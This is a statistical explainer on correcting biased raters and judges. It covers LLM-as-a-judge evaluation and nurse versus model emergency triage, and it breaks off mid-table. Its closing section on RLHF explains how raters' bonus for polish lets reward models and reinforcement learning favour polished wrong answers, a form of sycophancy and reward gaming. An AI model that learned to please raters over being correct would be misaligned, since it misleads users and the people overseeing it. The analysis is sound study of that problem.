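Now suppose lenient raters label the sample instead of experts, and pass 10 points more than the model's average. The model appears to be 10 points too low, so the estimate becomes 63 + 10 = 73%. That is the lenient rater's own pass rate, and the algebra shows why:

model's average − (model's average − labelers' average) = labelers' average

PPI removes the model's error only relative to whoever labeled the sample, so if those raters are lenient, the estimated pass rate will still be too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction has the same weakness if lenient raters supply the labels used to measure the model's error rates.

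Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem with 50,000 items. A model scored every item, two error-prone coders labeled a random 10%, and experts reviewed some of those. The coders tended to err on the same difficult items. When the correction treated the coders' majority label as the truth, its 95% intervals contained the true share of positive items in only 82% of runs in the easy setting, 57% in the medium setting and 43% in the hard setting. With expert labels, the intervals contained the true share in 94% to 95% of runs.

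The simulated coders were not lenient on average, but the coders in each run were presumably slightly too lenient or too strict. These biases were small enough that ignoring them sometimes gave a better estimate. In the hard setting, the typical error was 2.3 points with the coders' labels and 3.4 points with the expert correction, which used only about 500 expert labels. As with numerical scores, correcting the raters is worthwhile only when their bias is larger than the noise the expert sample adds.

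The experts' own errors affect the result in the same way. In another simulation by Chew and Williams, the experts were wrong on 5% of items, and their errors were related to the main predictor in a regression. The estimated effect of that predictor was 13% too low, and coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 94% to 78%.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method for projects without experts. The method needs at least three imperfect labels per item and assumes that their errors are independent once the true label and the item's observed features are known. This assumption would fail if raters shared a leniency that those features don't explain.

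### Which correction is more precise

Both corrections are versions of one formula:

estimate = experts' share of good answers + *λ* × (cheap judge's average over all items − its average on the expert sample)

The cheap judge can be either the rater or the model. If the rater passes 73% of all answers but only 70% of those in the expert sample, the sample probably contains too few good answers, so the formula raises the experts' figure by the 3-point difference times a weight *λ*. PPI uses a weight of 1, which would raise the figure by 3 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses 1/(*a* − *f*), which is 1.8 in the running example and would raise it by about 5.5 points. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, chooses the weight that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.66 here and would raise it by about 2 points.

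The next table gives 95% margins of error for the running example, with 100 expert labels and 10,000 other answers. The last row uses Bayes' rule to combine the rater's verdict with the discriminating model's probability for each answer, assuming their errors are independent.

| Method | Margin of error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 9.6 points | 100 |
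| Rogan-Gladen, rater's verdicts | 12.7 points | 57 |
| PPI, rater's verdicts | 8.2 points | 137 |
| PPI++, rater's verdicts | 7.7 points | 157 |
| PPI, model's probabilities | 7.6 points | 159 |
| PPI, combined probabilities | 6.5 points | 216 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than simply using the share of items the experts passed and ignoring the rater. The probabilities that combine the rater's and the model's judgments are the most useful. If the rater and the model share errors, Bayes' rule will give some wrong probabilities, but prediction-powered inference (PPI) will still remove the average error.

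In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also simulated 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges of varying accuracy. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. For a judge that was right 60% of the time on both classes, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

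They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI responses. They compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, using 414 to 494 human choices per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and the methods had access to only 10% of the human choices. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The standard formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human choices alone, would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. So these judges seem to have added nothing useful, even with the best correction.

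### Reusing error rates on new items

Unlike PPI, the Rogan-Gladen correction can carry over to items with a different share of good answers. In a weaker batch with only 20% good answers, the rater in the running example would pass 51%. The formula gives (0.51 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 20%, while subtracting the old 13-point error would give 38%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments, 43% of them similar, and used the formula to apply them to 65,704 pairs.

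This works only if the error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when they change. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Math | Biology |
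|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a gap *a* − *f* of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using the same error rates for both models made the comparison far worse than no correction, and the resulting interval indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was better.

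PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled sample, so an unlucky sample could explain the error. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to a similar overestimate.

Fiedler recommends reporting *a* − *f* for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to reuse error rates across models, but reuse can be unsafe even without one. In math, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still gave a wrong result with high confidence.

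### Using bounds on the error rates

Constrained maximum likelihood, used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), needs only a range for each error rate. It treats *s*, *a* and *f* as unknown and finds the values that make the observed data most probable, keeping *a* and *f* within the chosen ranges. An expert-labeled answer that is good and passed has probability *s* × *a*, one that is bad and passed has probability (1 − *s*) × *f*, and so on. An answer with only a verdict counts toward the overall pass rate.

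Without the bounds, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, so any advantage must come from the bounds. Earlier audits could supply them, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the expert sample, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true rate. If the rater passed 16 of the sample's 40 bad answers, the range for *f* would be about 32% to 49%.

On two real datasets, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more expert labels would achieve. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and using separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce.

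Wrong bounds cause an error that more data cannot remove. If the false-approval rate were 40% but an analyst fixed it at 30%, and used the correct pass rate for good answers, the estimate would approach (0.73 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 66% as the number of verdicts grew.

### Is the direction of leniency enough?

An analyst may know that raters are lenient without knowing how lenient. If the raters' pass rate is 73%, the possible values of the true pass rate depend on exactly what the analyst knows.

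| What the analyst knows | Possible share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Raters err more often on bad answers than on good ones | 0–100% |
| The pass rate is above the true share | below 73% |
| Raters reject at least 60% of bad answers | 55–100% |
| The pass rate is above the true share, and raters reject at least 60% of bad answers | 55% to just below 73% |

Raters who err more often on bad answers than on good ones may still give verdicts that contain no information about quality. For example, someone who passed a random 73% of all answers would be wrong on 73% of the bad ones and 27% of the good ones.

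Chen, Rambachan and Tamer suggest limiting the ratio of false approvals to false rejections, but only as a sensitivity check. In the running example, the false-approval rate is eight times the false-rejection rate. The random rater's ratio is 2.7, so even knowing that the ratio is at most eight would not exclude any share of good answers. A useful lower limit on that share requires evidence about how many bad answers the raters catch.

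Knowing the direction of a bias can help more when the bias comes from how the sample was chosen. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) combined limits on test accuracy with an assumption about the direction in which COVID testing was selective. Early in the pandemic, the bounds were tight enough to rule out a fatality rate like that of flu. Similarly, if experts were at least as likely to review bad answers as good ones, the share of good answers in their sample is a lower bound on the overall share, apart from sampling error.

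### Dividing a budget among models, raters and experts

Chew and Williams's method uses all three kinds of labels. For a pass rate with simple random samples, the estimate is the sum of

- the average prediction from the model's score, over all items;
- the average change in the prediction from taking the raters' verdicts into account, over the items they judged;
- the average difference between the experts' verdicts and that improved prediction, over the expert sample.

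In the running example, the variance of this estimate is

0.090 / (model labels) + 0.040 / (rater labels) + 0.110 / (expert labels)

The three numerators add up to 0.24, the variance of a single answer's true class. The model's labels explain 0.090 of it, the rater's another 0.040, and only expert labels can explain the rest. For a fixed budget, the best number of labels of each kind is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its numerator to its price per label.

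Suppose 10,000 answers already have model scores, an expert label costs $50, a rater label costs $1, and the budget is $10,000. Buying 200 expert labels gives a margin of error of 5.4 points. The best mix, 184 expert labels and 786 rater labels, lowers the margin to 5.0 points. If raters have already judged all 10,000 answers, buying 200 expert labels lowers it to 4.7 points. New rater labels are worth buying here only if an expert label costs at least 13 times as much as a rater label.

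*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) found that the benefit of mixing cheap and expensive ratings depends on the size of the cheap rater's errors, how much that size varies between items, and the variance of the expensive ratings.

The number of expert labels also depends on the precision required. For a margin of 5 points, the running example needs about 370 expert labels if they are used alone, or about 170 if every answer also has a combined rater and model prediction. A margin of 3 points raises these numbers to about 1,020 and 470. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating sample sizes and warns that treating predicted labels as true ones leads to samples that are too small.

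Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets a minimum of 15 human labels and suggests that the squared correlation between a judge's scores and those labels should be at least 0.4. A judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The lenient rater and the discriminating model each reach about 0.37, but their combination reaches 0.54. The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of false positives from uncorrected scores peaked when agreement was almost perfect, for many measures of agreement.

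### Choosing which items the experts see

An expert sample chosen for convenience can make the estimate worse. Suppose experts review only rejected answers, as happens when only students who fail can appeal. They find that 11% of those answers were good, so the rater appears severe, and PPI raises the pass rate from 73% to 84%. If they instead review only passed answers, they find that 22% were bad, and PPI lowers the pass rate to 51%.

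A simple random sample avoids this problem. So does any sample in which every item has a known chance of selection above zero, because the analyst can weight the results. For example, if experts review 50 passed and 50 rejected answers, the analyst can weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers. The expected net error is then 73% × 22% − 27% × 11%, or 13 points, and subtracting it from 73% gives the correct 60%.

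Unequal chances of selection can also make the sample more efficient. In the running example, the combined probability is close to 50% when the rater passes an answer that the model puts at 30%, or rejects one that it puts at 90%. Choosing these answers for expert review about two and a half times as often as the others would make an estimate from 100 expert labels as precise as one from about 122 randomly chosen labels.

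Chew and Williams suggest having raters label 10% to 20% of items and experts review 10% to 25% of those, concentrating on items where two raters disagree. The figures come from simulations of a single scenario, so they are only a starting point. Experts should also review some items on which the raters agree, because reviewing only disagreements would miss bad answers that both raters accept.

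## Nurse and model judgments in emergency triage

A wrong pass and a wrong rejection cancel out in a pass rate, but the corresponding mistakes in an emergency department have very different consequences. The triage nurse's ranking determines who sees a doctor first. Ranking a sick patient too low (undertriage) can delay treatment for a stroke or a severe infection, while ranking a patient too high (overtriage) takes beds and staff away from others.

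Overtriage counts as leniency because it gives patients a higher priority than the reference standard supports. Undertriage counts as severity and is usually more dangerous.

### Lenient overall, severe with a third of the sickest

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for those who need no tests or other resources. The level depends partly on vital signs and partly on the nurse's judgment.

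Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California. They judged each triage level by the care the patient later received. For example, a patient assigned level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two kinds of resources, such as blood tests and scans, counted as overtriaged. By these rules, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of patients and undertriaged 3.3%.

The nurses gave a level of 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who needed critical treatment, even though the result above makes them look lenient. They also gave one of those levels to 16.6% of the other patients. These rates imply roughly the following numbers for every 1,000 visits.

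| | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3, 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed critical treatment | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Did not need it | 161 | 808 | 969 |

Critical illness is rare, so nurses can miss a third of critical cases and still overtriage far more patients than they undertriage. The missed cases included patients in septic shock whom nurses had assigned to level 3 and stroke patients whom they had assigned to level 4.

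The balance of errors also varied by hospital and patient group. The highest undertriage rate among the 21 hospitals was three times the lowest, and the highest overtriage rate was 2.5 times the lowest. After adjustment for other characteristics, nurses undertriaged patients on insulin or similar diabetes drugs 30% more often than other patients, and overtriaged them 10% less often. They undertriaged Black patients 18% more often than White patients and also overtriaged them 5% more often. Triage was therefore less accurate for Black patients, and shifting their ratings in one direction can't correct that.

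### The direction depends on the definition of urgency

By contrast, Wyatt, Markussen and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients*, found more undertriage than overtriage in Norway. They counted overtriage only when a patient at one of the top two triage levels went home from the emergency department, and undertriage when a patient at a lower level died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. Among 205,488 patients in Bergen, they found 1,579 cases of undertriage and 7 of overtriage. Among 304,997 in Trondheim, they found 736 cases of undertriage and 22 of overtriage.

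The Norwegian hospitals used different triage systems from the Californian ones, but the definitions probably explain much of the contrast. The Norwegian rule did not count patients as overtriaged if nurses ranked them as urgent and doctors admitted them, even with a minor problem. A stricter definition of urgency raises the overtriage rate. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* studied 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and counted them as urgent only if they were admitted to a critical-care unit. By that standard, ESI levels overtriaged 65.5% of patients and undertriaged 1.3%.

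Comparisons between ethnic groups also depend on the measure used. Medical Xpress (2023) reported on a study of 249,829 visits in which White patients received more urgent levels than Black patients for most complaints. But a measure of the work each visit required was higher for Black patients, at 4.32 against 3.55 for chest pain. By that measure, nurses were too strict in assigning urgent levels to Black patients relative to White patients.

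Triage levels and hospital admissions can suggest opposite biases. In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025), Hispanic and Black children were less likely than White children to receive triage level 2 or 3. But those who did were also less likely to be admitted than White children at the same level. If admission reflects true need, nurses were more lenient with the Hispanic and Black children. If doctors admitted too few of those children, the comparison shows bias in admissions instead.

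None of these outcomes is fully independent of triage. A doctor may order more tests for a patient because a nurse ranked the patient as urgent, and the tests then make the ranking look correct. Measures based on the care received could therefore miss some overtriage.

### Why a 10% risk can justify a high priority

Even a perfectly accurate probability does not determine a triage level. The decision also depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs urgent care, *C*ᵤ the cost of undertriage and *C*ₒ the cost of overtriage. The expected costs are

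- high priority: (1 − *p*) × *C*ₒ
- low priority: *p* × *C*ᵤ

High priority is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C*ₒ / (*C*ₒ + *C*ᵤ)

If undertriage and overtriage are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If undertriage is 19 times as bad as overtriage, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

If 100 patients each have a 10% chance of needing urgent care, giving them all high priority causes about 90 overtriages, for a total loss of 90 units. Giving them all low priority causes about 10 undertriages, for a total loss of 190 units. High priority is therefore the right choice, even though about nine in ten don't need it.

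Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the probability, with the nurse's level as the verdict. At the Californian rates, a high level (1 or 2) has a likelihood ratio of about 4.0 in favor of critical need, and a lower level has a ratio of 0.41. If a model gives a patient a 2.7% risk and the nurse independently chooses a high level, the combined probability is about 10%. If the nurse chooses a low level, it is 1.1%. With a 5% threshold, the nurse's level determines the priority whenever the model's probability is between about 1.3% and 11%. Below that range the patient gets low priority whatever level the nurse chooses, and above it the patient gets high priority.

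*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared nurses with a model on 46,912 visits to Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, of which 9,123 ended in admission. The results show how the weight given to each type of error affects real predictions. Admission is not the same as urgency, but the calculation is identical. The table gives each false alarm a weight of one. The nurses' figures are approximate.

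| Judge | Missed admissions | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 3,210 | 5,400 | 8,610 | 34,290 |
| Model, 10% threshold | 516 | 16,026 | 16,542 | 20,670 |
| Model, 30% threshold | 2,668 | 4,195 | 6,863 | 28,207 |
| Model, 50% threshold | 4,986 | 1,230 | 6,216 | 46,104 |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the 50% threshold is the best of the three. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the 10% threshold is best, as the formula predicts for a calibrated model. The model was roughly calibrated. The hospitals admitted 11% of the patients to whom it gave a 10% to 20% chance of admission, and 51% of those to whom it gave a 40% to 50% chance.

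The right ratio depends on what the prediction is for. Nover and colleagues wanted to reserve beds early, and a false alarm could hold a bed for someone who goes home while another patient waits, so a high threshold may be better for that purpose. In triage, false alarms also do more harm as the department fills up. If a threshold labels half the waiting room urgent, nobody gets much priority, so a crowded department may have to rank patients by risk instead.

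### The benefit of the doubt

Nurses who are unsure about a patient may choose the higher priority to be safe, which the cost formula often supports. A 2026 study by Mila and colleagues examined this "benefit of the doubt" and found that nurses gave higher priority to some patients whom an algorithm rated lower-risk, but unequally across ethnic groups.

A nurse who disagrees with an algorithm is not necessarily being lenient. The nurse may have noticed something that is not in the algorithm's data, or the algorithm may underestimate the risk for one ethnic group. Patient outcomes can help separate these explanations. If the patients whom nurses moved up are as sick as others at the same triage level, the nurses had good reasons.

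If the extra priority is leniency, it would be wrong to apply the same correction to every patient. Suppose two groups of patients have equal size and equal risk, and nurses recognize 66% of the urgent patients in each. The nurses also assign a high priority level to 25% of the non-urgent patients in group A, but to only 10% of those in group B. Now consider patients who have a 1.3% risk according to the model and a high priority level from the nurse.

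| Group | Correct combined probability | Probability using the average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| B | 8.0% | 4.7% |

With a 5% threshold, the single correction removes high priority from both groups, although group B should keep it. Group B loses it because nurses were generous to other patients. Lowering every nurse's rating by the same fraction of a level would have a similar effect.

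Using separate error rates for each ethnic group would correct the calculation, but a hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to set priorities by ethnicity. It could instead look for the circumstances behind the unequal treatment, such as particular presenting complaints or the lack of an interpreter, and measure error rates in those circumstances. It would still need to check the results by ethnic group.

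### When nurses see the recommendation

Taylor and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) studied a tool that recommends a triage level and leaves the decision to the nurse. Three emergency departments in one American health system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before and after each introduction, a total of 174,648 visits. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and uses the study's data for an economic analysis.

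The tool estimates three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. If either of the first two passes a threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the risk of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can choose a different level.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
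| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The departments also handled 9.6% more visits. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

The shift toward less urgent levels could reflect a correction for overtriage or new undertriage, and the shares of patients at each level are not enough to distinguish the two. Patients were not randomly assigned to nurses with and without the tool. The earliest baseline period also fell in the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when conditions in emergency departments were unusual.

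Splitting the visits by whether the nurse agreed with the tool would not solve this problem. Nurses probably agree with it more often in clear cases, so better results after agreement could reflect easier patients. Cases in which nurses overrule a computer are still informative. Physician's Weekly summarized a study of 229,744 patients in which a computer proposed a level on the Canadian triage scale. Nurses changed 8.5% of the levels, mostly to more urgent ones. Compared with patients the computer placed at the same levels, patients placed by nurses at levels 1 and 2 had serious outcomes at least as often, and patients placed by nurses at levels 4 and 5 had them less often. This suggests that many of the changes were sound, although the outcomes included admissions and intensive-care consultations, which a nurse's level might itself influence.

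Some of the evidence for the American tool comes from people with commercial ties. Levin, Steinhart and Jeremiah Hinson, who also took part in the *NEJM AI* study, are listed in the economic analysis as affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics. In that analysis, Levin and colleagues call the tool TriageGO.

Their analysis also shows how uncertain the cost of overtriage is. They estimated that if a full department became 5% faster, a hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for the tool if most of the hospital's costs are fixed, but up to $4.69 if every extra visit costs as much as the average one.

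### When nurses predict separately

In the Mount Sinai study, nurses recorded a yes-or-no prediction of admission at the end of triage, and the researchers later combined it with the model's output. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 80.6% they would have achieved by predicting that nobody would be admitted. The model was right 86.7% of the time with a 50% threshold, and the combination was right 86.2% of the time.

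Nover and colleagues concluded that the nurses' predictions added nothing to the model. Mount Sinai's announcement, *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, nevertheless presented the study as showing how human expertise and machine learning can work together.

The model already used the triage notes and the nurse's ESI level, which was among its strongest predictors. The study tested whether an additional yes-or-no judgment from the nurse added anything to these inputs, so its result does not show that nurses' judgment is worthless.

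The method of combining the predictions was also crude. It predicted admission if more than half of the votes favored it. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse's vote could only remove admissions that the model had predicted. A logistic regression on the model's log-odds and the nurse's prediction would have been a better test.

A yes-or-no judgment doesn't record how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall, but better than the tool when they were confident. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the tool and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain.

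The *NEJM AI* study compared nurses who had a tool with nurses who did not, so it cannot show whether the tool alone would have done better. The Mount Sinai study cannot show whether advice would have improved the nurses' decisions, because it compared a model with and without an extra nurse prediction.

### How advice changes the value of agreement

When nurses see the model's recommendation, their errors depend on its errors. Suppose they adopt the recommendation half the time, whatever it is, and otherwise judge for themselves with the Californian error rates. The table gives the likelihood ratio that the nurse's triage level then provides in favor of critical need.

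| Tool recommends | Nurse chooses | Nurse judged alone | Nurse saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| High | Low | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Low | High | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Low | Low | 0.41 | 0.73 |

A nurse who agrees with the tool may only be repeating it, so agreement loses most of its value as evidence. In this model, nurses disagree only when they have made a separate judgment, so disagreement keeps its full value. If the tool gives a patient a 10% risk and recommends a high triage level, the nurse's agreement should raise the risk estimate to about 14%, not the 31% given by a formula that treats the nurse as independent.

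Recording the nurse's level first avoids this problem and allows the judgments to be combined later. But it takes extra time, and people who are less accurate than the model can benefit from its advice even if they only copy it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a randomized trial of 70 doctors who worked on diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, although seeing the AI first helped with final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group.

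The trial also suggested that doctors' answers can influence the system's. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's views, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on them anyway. To get two independent judgments, a hospital has to keep the clinician and the system from seeing each other's answers before giving their own.

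Independent diagnoses can complement each other well. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, language models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed.

### From the 2024 meta-analysis to its successors

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was for a time the main evidence on whether people and AI do better together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

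When people alone were more accurate than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. For example, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, while people with the AI managed 69%. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI again 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

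We can learn little from these figures about combining independent judgments with a formula, because in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the judge that scores better in an experiment sometimes does so by luck.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a self-updating version of the analysis by the same researchers. It covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, and the human checks of the agents' work were small. Dividing a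 task into parts for people and for AI was associated with better results, though the analysis does not show that the division caused them.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 study. Participants learned whether their answers were right in only 10 of them. When participants saw the AI's explanations but no outcomes, the human–AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better judge alone. With both explanations and outcomes, it performed 0.30 better, but the uncertainty range included no gain. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the papers may explain the result. The finding still matters for triage because a nurse who passes a patient on may never learn what happened to them.

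Berger and colleagues overstate how reliably statistically combining independent judgments beats both judges. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found almost no gain on language tasks from choosing between independent answers by confidence.

### How language models err in triage

Language models can also be lenient or severe. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital, using triage levels set by experienced nurses as the reference. With only a prompt, the model overtriaged 28.8% of patients and undertriaged 1.7%. When it could look up triage guidelines and similar past cases, overtriage fell to 12.7% and undertriage was 1.3%.

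For 226 of the visits, the researchers could also compare the triage levels with what happened later. The model with retrieval identified 95.4% of the high-risk patients, while the nurses who originally triaged them identified 90.0%. On an index that weighted errors by their harm, where lower is better, the model scored 13.7 per 100 patients with retrieval and 20.3 without it, while the nurses scored 19.5.

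A larger test in Greece was less encouraging. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the ESI levels assigned by seven models with those that emergency physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients. The best model matched the physicians' level 61.7% of the time. Because the physicians' levels were the reference standard, the study could not show whether the physician or the model was right when they disagreed.

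Tools that advise the public can dangerously underestimate how urgent a case is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covered 960 responses from the service, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service undertriaged 52% of emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of impending respiratory failure it recommended seeing a doctor within one or two days.

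Newer models also make more of these errors when the stakes are higher. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems.

| Model | Overtriage, all cases | Undertriage, all cases | Undertriage, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% | 16% |
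| Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

Part of the increase is unavoidable, because a model cannot undertriage a patient who belongs at the lowest level. But the cost formula depends on the high-risk rate, which an overall error rate would understate.

When relatives played down the symptoms in the ChatGPT Health test, the advice for borderline cases also changed, usually toward less urgent care. A nurse who hears the same reassurance may make the same mistake. Recording the two judgments separately would not then make them independent, because both would rest on the same misleading account.

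## How lenient approvals affect a reward model

A lenient rating in a language model's training data can affect every answer the model later gives, because the ratings train a reward model whose scores guide the language model's training. Equal leniency toward all answers does little harm. But if raters are more lenient toward a recognizable kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common, and the raters' earlier error rates no longer apply.

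### From labels to a trained model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes RLHF in four steps:

1. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, developers combine their judgments, for example by majority vote.
3. A reward model learns to predict these judgments and can then score any answer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

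Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

chance that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

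### Equal leniency cancels in comparisons

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so if a rater gives every answer the same undeserved bonus, the bonus cancels out, as it does in a ranking. It changes neither the rater's choices nor the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. A reward of 2 therefore means only that an answer is better than one with a reward of 1, not that it is good.

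Leniency does not cancel when raters judge each answer separately.

| Type of label | Accurate raters | Equally lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of answers worth 1.0 and 0.5 | Better answer wins 62% | Better answer wins 62% |
| Average pass label (pass = 1), good and bad answers | 1 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.40 |
| Stars for answers worth 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 5 and 3 |

The damage depends on how developers use the scores. Adding a star to every answer would not by itself change which answers reinforcement learning favors, because that depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt. The narrower gap in the pass labels would mainly weaken the training signal. Inflated scores matter more if developers keep only answers above a fixed score or treat the average score as a measure of quality.

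Separate ratings can also reverse the order of two answers if a lenient person rates one and a severe person rates the other. Adjusting for each rater's severity can correct this.

### A bonus for polish reverses the order

Suppose a correct but plain answer is worth 1.0 and a polished wrong answer is worth 0.5. Raters should prefer the correct answer in 62% of comparisons. If they add a bonus of 0.8 for polish, the wrong answer's apparent value rises to 1.3, and they prefer the correct answer only 43% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer 0.3 higher than the correct one. Collecting more comparisons would make the 43% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

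Any bonus below 0.5 would have narrowed the gap without reversing it, so leniency toward polish is most harmful when a wrong answer is nearly as good as the right one.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the difference. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, each answer's share after training is proportional to

original share × exp(*β* × reward)

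where *β* is the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pursues reward relative to that penalty. The table assumes that the model originally gives the two answers equally often.

| Optimization pressure *β* | Correct answers, accurate labels | Correct answers, labels with the polish bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
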